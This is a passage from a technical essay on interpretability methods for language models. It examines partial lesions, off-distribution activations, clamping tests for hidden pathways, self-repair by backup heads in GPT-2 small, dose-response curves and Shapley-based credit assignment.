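A better test would compare the straight line between two states with a route between the same two states that passes only through natural ones. If the jump marks a boundary between meanings, it should remain on the natural route, at the point where the meaning changes. If unnatural midpoints cause the jump, it should disappear on the natural route. Testing for error correction also requires pushing states a short distance off the natural route and following them through the layers. If the layers correct errors, these displacements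 should shrink, while equally long displacements along the route should persist.

The weekday and grid experiments are partial versions of the first comparison, and they favour the artefact explanation for those tasks. However, the weekday result was much weaker when Oozeer and colleagues confined both paths to the same 64 directions. Weekdays and grid positions have natural values in between, but it is less clear what natural route would connect "very" with "in", so the sharpest plateaus may be the hardest to test this way.

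## When an unnatural state misleads and when it does not

Whatever causes the jump between "very" and "in", the model's output at each point between them is a fact about the model, because the weights define an output for every possible activation, natural or not. The same is true of partial lesions. If scaling a head to α = 0.4 lowers the logit difference from 3.6 to 2.1, anyone who repeats the run will also get 2.1.

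Working out what the head does in normal operation takes further assumptions. The drop might come from losing 60% of the head's usual signal, or from a later neuron that fires only when the head is near 0.4, which never happens on ordinary text. Which explanation is right matters to someone who wants to know how the intact model finds the name, but not to someone who plans to use the model with the head at 0.4.

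### From "off-distribution" to "uninformative"

A common objection to partial lesions is that the intermediate states are off-distribution, so the results are uninformative. Written out in full, the argument has more steps than that:

1. The lesion puts the network in a joint state that natural inputs don't produce.
2. From this state, later layers do something they don't do on natural inputs.
3. The measured output depends on that unusual activity.
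4. The experimenter wants to know how the intact network works on natural inputs.
5. The output is therefore poor evidence about what the experimenter wants to know.

Step 1 is nearly always true, for ordinary ablations as well as partial ones. Step 2 doesn't follow from it, because step 2 is a claim about the weights of the later layers, which may ignore the change or partly undo it. Finlayson and colleagues inserted synthetic states midway through a model and found that the states' lengths at first changed abnormally from layer to layer, often shrinking where natural states grow. After more layers, their growth approached the natural rate. They interpret this as the model moving the states towards more natural regions. Those regions could still be the wrong ones, in which case the later computation would be ordinary but carry the wrong content.

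Step 3 can fail even when step 2 holds, since an unusual neuron may write something that doesn't affect the logit difference. Step 4 depends on what the experimenter wants to learn. When the name movers in GPT-2 small weaken, backup heads compensate. This compensation distorts an estimate of what the name movers normally contribute, but it is what someone studying self-repair wants to find. Grant and colleagues likewise stress that whether a divergence from natural states is harmful depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support.

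### Changes that later layers ignore

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it does not affect later layers. Suppose two neurons always have equal outputs and the next layer depends only on their sum. Changing their outputs from (2, 2) to (1, 3) creates a pair that never occurs naturally, but the sum is still 4. If h = (2, 2) is the original output, the change v = (−1, 1) is in the null space of the next layer's weight matrix W, so Wv = 0 and W(h + v) = Wh.

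They extend this idea to everything after the edited layer. If ψ is the function that the remaining layers compute, a change v is harmless for a set of states when ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every state x in the set. Such a change doesn't undermine claims about ψ as a whole, but it can undermine claims about the layers inside ψ, since two of them could respond to the change in ways that cancel out.

In their other harmless case, later layers use only the sign of a component's output. If the component outputs only 5 or −5, scaling it to α = 0.4 gives 2 or −2. These values are unnatural, but the later layers respond as usual, so the dose-response curve is flat for every α above 0. This correctly shows that the size of the output doesn't matter, which natural inputs can't show because they never vary the size alone.

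### Pathways that natural inputs never switch on

A pernicious divergence activates a pathway that natural inputs do not. In one example from Grant and colleagues, a small network sums the outputs of three ReLU units and answers A if the total is positive and B otherwise. The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. The third unit outputs 0 on all four.

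To turn a B state into an A state, an experimenter adds the difference between the two averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The state (0, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to A as intended. But the first two units, which produce this answer on natural inputs, both output 0, and the total of 0.5 comes entirely from the third unit.

A weaker intervention would have left this unit silent. Adding a fraction t of the difference gives it an input of 1.5t − 1, so it switches on only when t exceeds two thirds. In other networks, the middle of the path is the problem. Suppose a neuron h outputs only 0 or 6, and the output depends on

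ReLU(h − 1) − 2 × ReLU(h − 3) + ReLU(h − 5)

At h = 6 the three terms are 5, −6 and 1, which sum to 0. At h = 0 they are all 0. Zero ablation therefore has no effect, but halving h to 3 gives 2 − 0 + 0 = 2. This result correctly describes the network's response to h = 3, but it corresponds to nothing in the network's normal operation.

The effect of a hidden pathway can also depend on context. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context value to their example. The same intervention gives A when the context value is below 0.75 but C when it is 0.9, even though no natural state gives C at 0.9. An experimenter who tested only low context values would miss the change.

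### Training an intervention to stay close

Grant and colleagues propose a remedy for use with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses gradient descent to find directions in activation space that encode a chosen variable, so that swapping the values along those directions between prompts changes the answer as intended. They add an auxiliary loss to keep the swapped states near natural ones. If a swapped state is meant to encode "red" and "large", the target is the average of natural states that encode both. The loss grows with the distance and the angle between the swapped state and this target.

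In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, giving this loss a small weight brought the swapped states closer to natural ones without reducing the accuracy of the swaps. In the synthetic network where this kind of loss had removed most of the distance, the directions also transferred better to classes left out of the search. Over 30 searches, the distance from natural states accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes.

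Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller divergence reduces the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out. The loss would also be hard to apply to an ordinary partial lesion, because nothing is left to train once the experimenter has chosen α and the reference value. It also needs a natural state as its target, and there may be none in which a component's information is half present.

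### The dispute over subspaces

Researchers had already argued about dormant pathways in work on patching single directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden units that outputs its input x. The units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is 0 for every input. Patching a run on input 1 with values from a run on input 5, along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The patch works as if this direction stored the input.

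They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Patching a learned direction in an MLP block reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. The reduction fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of the direction that the block's output matrix maps to zero, and patching the whole block increased the logit difference by 8%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of test. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and still by 127.5% after they removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers.

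Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test also rejects the third unit of the toy network, which plainly carries the signal. Removing the ignored part of that unit's direction makes patching from 5 into 1 give 1.8 instead of 5. They also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. In their view, such results reflect how networks spread information across units and should not be called illusions.

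The toy patch changed one direction and left the others alone, which matters for partial lesions. Blending the whole hidden state halfway from (1, 0, 1) to (5, 0, 5) instead gives (3, 0, 3), so the second unit stays at 0 and the output is 3. Weakening a whole component evenly can't separate directions that normally vary together inside it, although it can still separate the component from the rest of the network.

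### Planted pathways

The dispute over GPT-2 was hard to settle because nobody knew for certain which pathway produced each answer. Liu and Chen removed this uncertainty by planting the pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 928 configurations and about 1.4 million interventions. The tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject.

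Most configurations added 24 units to a layer after the edited one. Each unit fires only if its input exceeds a threshold just above the highest value on any benchmark prompt. The units act in one of four ways:

- as new neurons that write directly to the output
- by driving one existing neuron
- by driving 64 existing neurons
- by driving 128 existing neurons, with each one clipped to its natural range

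After an intervention produced the intended answer, Liu and Chen switched the planted units off. If the answer flipped, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

Distance from natural states at the edited site did worse than guessing at identifying wrong-route successes on "he" or "she", and it helped little on verb agreement. On verb agreement, a randomly chosen wrong-route success was farther from natural states than a randomly chosen genuine one only 20% to 62% of the time, depending on the model and the type of pathway. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change switch the answer, whereas genuine successes often require larger changes.

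Distance was more useful when they included failed interventions and used it to identify those that got most of their decision margin from a planted pathway. Those interventions had the larger distance 53% to 84% of the time. Distance therefore gives some information about unusual downstream activity, but it is a poor guide to which correct answers to trust.

### Clamping the later layers

The test that Liu and Chen propose checks steps 2 and 3 of the argument directly:

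1. Run the model on natural prompts and record the range of each later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
2. Apply the intervention and note the answer.
3. Run it again, but force every later neuron to stay within its range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference disappears, as a fraction of its typical size on natural prompts.

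In the example with neurons A and B, halving A activated a later neuron that is silent on all natural inputs. Clamping that neuron to its natural range, 0 to 0, silences it again. If the logit difference then hardly changes, the unusual activity didn't matter to the answer.

In the three versions where individual neurons leave their ranges, the test gave wrong-route successes the higher score 82% to 100% of the time. This is mostly a sanity check, since these pathways have exactly the property the test is designed to detect. The version with clipped neurons is harder, and the figure fell to 39% to 70% in the three larger models. In GPT-2 small, it was 94% on verb agreement but 54% on "he" or "she".

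The neuron h that outputs only 0 or 6 shows why clamping can fail. At half strength, the three later neurons output 2, 0 and 0. On natural inputs they output either 0, 0 and 0 or 5, 3 and 1. Each value is therefore within its usual range (provided that both values of h occur with the same answer), so clamping changes nothing and the spurious effect of 2 remains. Moving the three values to the nearest point on the line through the two natural combinations removes the effect, because the output is 0 everywhere on that line.

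Liu and Chen tested a version of this correction that moves the later activity towards nearby natural states before clamping. With clipped neurons, it raised the figure to 73–85% for both Pythia models and for Qwen on verb agreement. On "he" or "she", it did little better than guessing for GPT-2 (57%) and slightly worse than guessing for Qwen (48%).

Hidden pathways are a bigger problem when a method searches for an intervention. When Liu and Chen ran DAS on models with pathways of the three easily detected types, at least 80% of its successes on "he" or "she" relied mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in the later layers reduced this share from nearly 100% to below 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. Methods that optimize gates or masks also search, so they may be more likely to exploit unnatural states than a partial lesion with a preset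 α, which involves no search.

### How often it happens in unmodified models

Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the original models and added the task with Mary and John. They flagged a success if clamping removed more than the typical natural logit difference. They flagged at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions for any model and task.

The exception came from a restricted form of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found or the main directions in which states vary. In Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and Chen flagged 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement when they excluded one main direction, and 47 of 155 when they excluded four. On the choice between "he" and "she", they flagged 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 with the same exclusions. The neurons are active on natural prompts, but the interventions pushed them outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases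 candidates, because clamping can trigger compensation in later layers and there is no known correct route to compare with. In Pythia-6.9B, they flagged none of the 2,232 successes from the same restricted search with one main direction excluded.

These low rates are evidence only against pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In models with planted pathways, the same criterion flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-route successes that used such pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that worked through clipped neurons. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss an unusual response in a backup attention head.

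Liu and Chen always applied full patches at full strength, but they varied the strength of other interventions. They shifted states towards the average for the other answer by between 0.1 and 5 times the full difference, or between 0 and 3 times. They scaled the swaps that DAS had learned on the unmodified models by between 0.2 and 4. They drew these strengths uniformly, so only about a fifth to a third of the graded interventions were weaker than a full one, and the rest were stronger. They did not report results by strength, so we can't tell from their results whether half-strength interventions are riskier than full ones. They also did not scale any individual head or neuron towards zero or its mean.

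### What distance can and cannot tell about a partial lesion

A partial lesion can mislead even when it stays close to natural states, as the clipped pathways show, and a lesion far from them can be harmless. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set distance thresholds low enough to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. Those thresholds also flagged 93% to nearly 100% of the harmless changes that had no effect on later layers. The clamping test flagged none of these harmless changes.

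Getting the expected answer doesn't settle the matter either. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared two kinds of intervention that both produce the expected answer. In one experiment, they trained language models with 7 billion parameters to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each. They then changed one bit of the state inside the model without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, a Qwen model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for control edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. This is much better evidence about the bit's normal role than one changed answer would be, because later layers used the new value according to the rules of the task.

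The other experiment added steering vectors to make models carry out a task, such as translating into Spanish. The vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They produced 54% of the effect of copying in the natural states at every remaining layer in Qwen, and 82% in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened the vectors to natural length, the effects fell to 0.7% and 1.7%. The Qwen result is about what we would expect if the effect were proportional to the vector's length (54% divided by 77 is 0.7%), so it is not evidence of a threshold. Copying in the natural state at just one layer also had almost no effect, so the large vectors did not work by recreating that state.

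Even when the replacement value is completely natural, the measured effect can differ from the component's own contribution. Suppose the output is the product of a head's activation and another component's activation, and both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on a second prompt. Patching the second prompt's value into the head on the clean run lowers the output by 1, but patching the clean value into the head on the second run does not change the output. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between these two effects the interaction, and proves that it is zero if the output depends linearly on the later residual stream over the relevant states.

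For six heads in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched activation gradually from its clean value to its value on another prompt. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. If the head's total effect also grows in proportion, the interaction makes up the same share of it at half strength as at full strength. In that case, a milder lesion shrinks the interaction in absolute terms but doesn't isolate the head's own contribution.

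Applying the clamping test to a dose-response curve would take one extra run for each α. Where the clamped and unclamped curves agree, the effect doesn't depend on later MLP neurons leaving their usual ranges. If the curves differ only at intermediate values of α, the effect there depends on out-of-range activity that neither end of the path requires. Even where the curves agree, the neurons may still form an unnatural combination, as they do when h is at half strength.

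## What a dose-response curve of partial knockout shows

A dose-response curve plots a measured output against the strength of a partial lesion. In July 2026, Gong and colleagues published a five-point curve for scaling GPT-2 small's name-mover heads together.

| Scaling factor α | Logit difference | Lost in this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.583 | |
| 0.75 | 2.502 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 | 2.441 | 0.061 |
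| 0.25 | 2.398 | 0.043 |
| 0 | 2.357 | 0.041 |

The endpoint gap is the difference between the two ends of the curve, here 0.226. An ordinary ablation measures this and nothing else. (The paper's main experiment gave a gap of 0.284 for the same ablation, so differences of a few hundredths between experiments mean little.)

The slope at the intact end measures how sensitive the output is to a slight weakening. Over the first quarter of the scaling, the logit difference fell by 0.324 per unit of α. At that rate, full ablation would have lowered it by 0.324, 43% more than it actually did. Ranking heads by this slope, as Michel and colleagues do, would therefore overestimate the damage from removing the name movers.

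Curvature is the change in slope along the curve. Here the slope falls by about half, from 0.324 to 0.164. A threshold is a value of α at which the output changes abruptly. This curve has no obvious threshold, but with five points we could locate one only to within a quarter of the range, and we can't distinguish a jump between two tested doses from a steep slope.

A reversal is a point at which the output changes direction as the lesion deepens. Ahmad and colleagues found one in head 11.10 of GPT-2 small, which normally lowers the right answer's score. As they weakened the signal in name movers 9.6 and 9.9, the head's contribution first fell and then rose. Head 11.10 reads the name movers largely through head 10.7, and the shape of its curve depended on how 10.7 responded to the lesion. When Ahmad and colleagues clamped 10.7 as well, the reversal disappeared, and a straight line explained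 97% of the variation in 11.10's response, up from 41%.

### Relabelling the dose

The scale of the horizontal axis is partly a matter of choice. Suppose the logit difference falls from 3 to 0 in proportion to α, so that plotting it against α gives a straight line. Another experimenter might plot it against α², the fraction of the activation's squared length that remains. The state at α = 0.5 then has a dose of 0.25 but keeps half of the logit difference, so the same measurements form a curve that is shallow near the intact end and steep near full ablation.

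Relabelling the dose axis preserves the endpoint gap, any reversal and the existence of a jump, but changes the slope, the curvature and the position of a threshold. Calling a response proportional therefore requires stating which measure of dose it is proportional to.

The choice is harder when the experimenter can take different routes to the same lesion. Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers by scaling them down together and, separately, by ablating them one after another. Both routes left the backup heads' outputs 15% longer. Scaling lengthened them in nearly equal steps of 3.6% to 3.9%. Ablating one head at a time lengthened them by 3.1%, then a further 5.1%, then 6.8%, so the response appears to accelerate only on this route.

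### Averaging over prompts

Suppose each of ten prompts has a logit difference of 3 until α falls below that prompt's threshold, and 0 after that. The thresholds are 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. At α = 0.8, two prompts have dropped to 0 and the average is 2.4. At 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the averages are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. These points lie on a straight line, although no prompt responds in proportion to α. Testing more doses would show ten small steps, but with a thousand prompts the steps would be hard to see.

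Thresholds can be spread out like this even when the network has only one threshold. If a later neuron fires whenever a head's output is above 2, it stops firing at α = 0.33 on a prompt where the head outputs 6, at 0.5 where the head outputs 4, and at 0.8 where it outputs 2.5. The dose λ has the same problem because its units depend on the contrast within each pair of prompts. An activation of 2 has a dose of 0 if the clean and partner values are 3 and 1, but a dose of +0.5 if they are 2.5 and 0.5.

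The spread across prompts can show differences that don't appear in the average. At α = 0.4 in the first example, four prompts are at 3 and six are at 0, so the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.47. If every prompt responded in proportion, all ten would be at 1.2 and the standard deviation would be zero.

### A flat start without a backup

A curve that barely falls at first does not necessarily mean that something is compensating. Kacser and Burns (1981), in *The Molecular Basis of Dominance*, explained a similar pattern in genetics without any compensation. An organism with only one working copy of a gene may make half the usual amount of an enzyme and still look normal. They argued that many enzymes share control of the flux, the rate at which a metabolic pathway makes its product, so halving one of them hardly slows the pathway. As a simple illustration with no backup enzyme,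 let the flux be E/(E + 0.1), where the enzyme level E is normally 1. Halving the enzyme lowers the flux from 0.909 to 0.833, a loss of only 8%. The enzyme has to fall to about 8% of its normal level before the flux halves.

A component whose output feeds into a saturating layer would produce the same curve. To distinguish saturation from self-repair, an experimenter has to hold the other components at their intact outputs while scaling the first one down. A faster fall in the curve means the other components were compensating, and an unchanged curve means they were not.

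### Self-repair before 2025

The early evidence for self-repair came from complete ablations. After Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers, McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model as it recalled facts. A later attention layer often compensated by contributing more to the answer. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. They also found late MLP blocks that normally push down the most probable token but do so less after an ablation.

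Rushing and Nanda ablated individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a special task. Other components usually restored only part of a head's lost effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded what the head had contributed. Besides the change in normalization, Rushing and Nanda found small groups of neurons that normally counteract a head's output and stop when the head is gone. They thought a single mechanism was unlikely to explain all self-repair.

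### Removing the name movers by quarters

At each step of the scaling, Gong and colleagues also measured the length of the eight backup name movers' outputs relative to the intact model, and how much further the logit difference dropped when they ablated a backup on top of the partial lesion. They took the same measurements on randomly chosen heads.

| α of the name movers | Output length, backups | Output length, random heads | Further drop, backups | Further drop, random heads |
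|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.047 | −0.004 |
| 0.75 | 1.038 | 1.002 | 0.062 | −0.009 |
| 0.5 | 1.077 | 1.003 | 0.076 | −0.014 |
| 0.25 | 1.114 | 1.005 | 0.090 | −0.019 |
| 0 | 1.150 | 1.006 | 0.104 | −0.023 |

Both backup columns rise from the first step and in nearly equal amounts. If the backups shared a switch that turned on at α = 0.4, both columns would be flat until then. The backups also contributed in the intact model, where ablating one lowered performance by 0.047 on average, almost half as much as after the name movers were removed.

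The output lengths understate the change. Each head's direct contribution to the logit difference depends on which direction it writes in as well as how much it writes. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers completely, these contributions changed as follows:

| Heads | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
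| 133 other heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The backups' contribution tripled while their outputs grew only 15% longer, so most of the increase probably came from a change in the outputs' direction. The other heads, which nobody had labelled as backups, offset slightly more of the loss than the backups did. They include 10.7 and 11.10, the two heads that normally work against the right answer, so much of the repair could come from heads working against it less.

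To test whether the backups' response mattered, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and then froze the eight backups at their intact outputs, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This test separates self-repair from saturation, and it shows that the backups were compensating. Freezing eight random heads lowered the logit difference by 0.27, but with a standard deviation of 0.37 across four sets of prompts. They froze heads only after complete ablation, so the experiment doesn't show how much the backups repair when the name movers are only half ablated.

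### A line through the natural range

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that these heads, like any component that appears to compensate, have a fixed sensitivity to the component being lesioned. In their account, this sensitivity is already present in the intact model, and ablation only makes it visible.

On the true/false task, they measured how a later neuron or other direction responds to the core, meaning the one or two neurons that matter most for the verdict. The measurement has four steps:

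1. Clamp the core to a dose λ, where +1 is its clean value and −1 is its value on the partner prompt.
2. Measure the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the tokens for the right verdict minus the average for the wrong one.
3. Replace the later direction's activation with its value on the partner prompt, computed with the core at the matching dose there.
4. Record how much of the margin disappears. This is the direction's contribution, E(λ).

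A positive E means that the direction supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it works against it. Between λ = +1 and λ = −1, they found that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. The intercept, own, is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. They call one with a positive slope a relay.

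They tested 81 directions, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Those proportions may not hold for directions chosen in another way.

They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. This shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. Joining the measured points on either side of each new dose gave about a quarter of the fitted line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The bend is small, since allowing for it changed the typical slope by only 0.6% to 2.5%.

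Outside the natural range, the line soon fails. For one neuron in Gemma 2 9B, the fitted intercept is −0.22 and the slope is −0.73, averaging over true and false statements:

| Dose λ | Measured contribution | Line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1.07 | −0.94 |
| −1 | +0.54 | +0.51 |
| −3 | +1.63 | +1.96 |
| −5 | +1.88 | +3.42 |
| −7 | +1.97 | +4.87 |

The neuron works against the correct verdict in the intact model and supports it after the core's signal reverses. Its contribution hardly changes beyond λ = −3. Of the 68 directions with reliable slopes, only ten continued to follow their linear trends beyond λ = −1.

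### Recruited or released

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant heads that become active after damage, while Ahmad and colleagues describe an opposition that is already present in the intact network and that damage releases. The dose-response curve may look similar in both cases, because a dormant backup need not have a threshold of damage below which it stays inactive.

Gong and colleagues model the output of a circuit with a perfectly dormant backup as q + (1 − q)b. Here q is the name movers' signal, which is 1 when they are present and 0 when they are gone, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. When q = 1, the output is 1 whatever the backup does, so ablating the backup has no effect. When q = 0, the output depends entirely on the backup. They consider only these two cases, but if q can take values in between, ablating the backup lowers the output by 1 − q. The effect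 of a backup that does nothing in the intact model therefore grows in exact proportion to the damage, starting with the smallest lesion.

The affine law also allows this. The sign of γ shows which way a contribution changes, while own + γ gives the contribution in the intact model. Three counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues found in Mistral 7B have very different roles there, according to their fitted lines:

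| Direction | Core intact (λ = +1) | Core neutral (λ = 0) | Core reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 8773, layer 31 | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |
| Neuron 4907, layer 24 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| A direction in head 22.20 | +0.22 | +0.30 | +0.39 |

The neuron in layer 31 fits the description of a component that opposes the answer less as the core weakens. The one in layer 24 contributes almost nothing in the intact model and starts to help when the core weakens, as one would expect of a dormant backup. The direction in head 22.20 already helps in the intact model and helps more as the core weakens, although the line fits it less well than it fits the other two. All three have negative slopes, so a negative slope alone doesn't show that a component was opposing the answer before the lesion.

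There is other evidence that the sensitivity exists before any lesion. Using only the weights, Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which each core neuron writes with the directions that later components read. In all four models, better-aligned components tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But alignment doesn't predict whether a component is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the component's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope. This correlation is also compatible with dormant backups, since a backup that responds to the name movers must be connected to them somehow.

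It would count against Ahmad and colleagues if a component didn't respond to a slight weakening of the core and turned on only after a large one. They acknowledge that their results don't rule this out.

### Could averaging have made the lines straight?

The near-equal steps that Gong and colleagues found are averages over the eight backup heads and over the prompts in four sets. The paper gives no curves for individual prompts. If the heads switched on at different values of α on different prompts, or if each head had its own threshold, the averages could look just as even. The table therefore rules out a single switch at the same α for all heads and prompts, but not separate switches at many different values of α.

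Ahmad and colleagues also average over prompts at each dose, using 478 to 598 pairs per model for their curves and held-out tests. However, they report how large each average is relative to its standard error, which allows a rough check of whether individual prompts jump between two values. On true statements, the Gemma neuron's average contribution was −1.42 with the core intact, +0.47 at λ = −1 and +1.22 at λ = −7. If each prompt made a single jump from −1.42 to +1.22, 72% of prompts would need to have jumped by λ = −1 to produce the average there, and the standard deviation between prompts would be about 1.2. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.16.

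Nearly all prompts must therefore have been close to the average at that dose, partway between the two extremes. This rules out a single large jump per prompt for that neuron, but several small jumps remain possible, as does a jump between λ = +1 and −1 followed by a gradual rise. The same calculation for the strongest counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B gives a standard deviation of about 0.7, whereas single jumps would give 3.3. GPT-2's backups are unlikely to work completely differently, but neither calculation tests them.

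### Effects that depend on the rest of the network

A straight recruitment curve is less distinctive than it seems, because smooth networks tend to produce one over short distances. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed in June 2026 that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network can be written as

interaction = (change in the component) × (average curvature) × (change in the rest)

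The two changes are vectors, each the difference between the clean prompt and a second prompt, and the curvature is that of the output as a function of the residual stream. Moving the component only a fraction 1 − α of the way shrinks the first factor to 1 − α of its full size. Unless the curvature varies a lot along the way, the interaction grows almost in proportion to the patch distance, as it did for the six heads tested.

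Their results for name mover 9.9 show how large the interaction can be. Removing the head's clean activation from a run on the clean prompt lowered the logit difference by 0.29, while inserting that activation into a run on the second prompt raised the logit difference by 2.58. Both experiments switch the head between the same two activations, so the gap between a dose-response curve's endpoints can differ about ninefold depending on which prompt the rest of the network is processing.

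Interactions also help explain the backups' even steps. Gong and colleagues prove that removing the name movers changes a backup's effect by the sum of all its interactions with them. If the output is linear in each name mover's strength, scaling all three to α multiplies the interactions with one name mover by 1 − α, those with two by (1 − α)², and those with all three by (1 − α)³. Near-equal steps therefore suggest that interactions with single name movers dominate, or that those with two or three cancel out.

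Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They ranked heads by how much removing the name movers increased the effect of ablating each one. A documented backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time with all interactions included, and 93% with only pairwise interactions.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how individual heads' effects change when the name movers are ablated. The heads that changed most were also those with the steepest slopes in Ahmad and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment:

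| Head | Change in effect after ablating the name movers | Slope γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | +0.10 | −0.012 |
| 11.9 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | At most 0.02 in size | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | At most 0.02 in size | −0.004 |

The agreement is notable because the two experiments used different replacement values, and Ahmad and colleagues clamped only two of the three name movers. It also suggests that each description of self-repair is right about some heads. Heads 10.7 and 11.2 fit the account of released opposition, because their effects were negative in the intact model (−1.25 and −0.36) and became positive after the ablation. Head 10.2 behaved like a recruited backup, with an effect that rose from near zero (+0.05) to +0.31.

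Heads 10.10 and 10.1 are also documented backups, but they had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. The evidence is less clear for head 10.6, which Gong and colleagues use as their example of a dormant backup. In their experiment, its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21, but Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its slope from zero in their main GPT-2 analysis. When they used different comparison values, all ten later heads they tested had reliable slopes.

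### Measurements that would settle more

A sound dose-response curve needs more than one reference value, but Gong and colleagues scaled the name mover heads only towards zero. Their ranking of backup heads was similar with mean, resampled and random replacements, but those were complete ablations. A second series of quarter steps, this time towards the mean, would give a curve to compare with the first.

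The plot should also show a separate line for each prompt and each head. If there are too many to plot, it can show the standard deviation at every dose instead. This requires no further measurements, and in the ten-prompt example it distinguishes scattered switches from a proportional response. Extra doses are most useful where individual lines bend, because a jump between two measured doses can otherwise go unnoticed.

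Random heads are a weak control for the name movers, since removing them usually does less damage. For complete ablations, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, change to the output and depth in the network. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, since a documented backup ranked above another head only about 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Scaling the matched sets down in steps of a quarter would show whether the backups' even growth is a response to losing the name movers in particular or to any damage of that size.

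Finally, the plot should mark the component's natural range. On the λ axis, the natural activations at +1 and −1 are the obvious endpoints of this range, although the joint states between them may still be unnatural. On the α axis, the experimenter has to measure the range. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on the current prompt and between 4 and 6 on similar prompts. If the reference value is zero, the neuron's output falls outside its usual range when α is below 0.8. If the reference value is a mean of 4.5, the output stays within that range along the whole curve.

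## Dividing credit by integrating along the path

Scaling the three name movers down together shows how much the logit difference depends on the group, but not how much of the drop is due to each head. Measuring each head's effect separately isn't enough to divide the drop, because the separate effects may not add up to the joint effect. Game theory offers two ways to divide the total, one using only all-or-none lesions and the other using the whole ablation path.

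### Restoring components in turn or all together

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, starts with every component ablated and restores them one at a time. Each component gets credit for the change in the output when it returns. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

share of i = average over orders of [v(components restored before i, plus i) − v(components restored before i)]

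Here v is the output with the listed components intact and the rest ablated. Suppose two components have activations h₁ and h₂, both 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, and a later layer computes y = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − 1). The output is 0 with neither component, 0 with only h₁, 1 with only h₂ and 2 with both. Restoring h₁ first gives h₁ a credit of 0 and h₂ a credit of 2. Restoring h₂ first gives each a credit of 1. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 0.5 for h₁ and 1.5 for h₂.

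The Aumann–Shapley value restores all the components together, by degrees. Imagine cutting each component into 1,000 equal slivers and restoring the slivers in random order. At any moment, about the same fraction α of every component is back, so the network moves along the straight ablation path. Each sliver earns its own size times the slope of the output at that point. As the slivers get smaller, a component's total credit approaches

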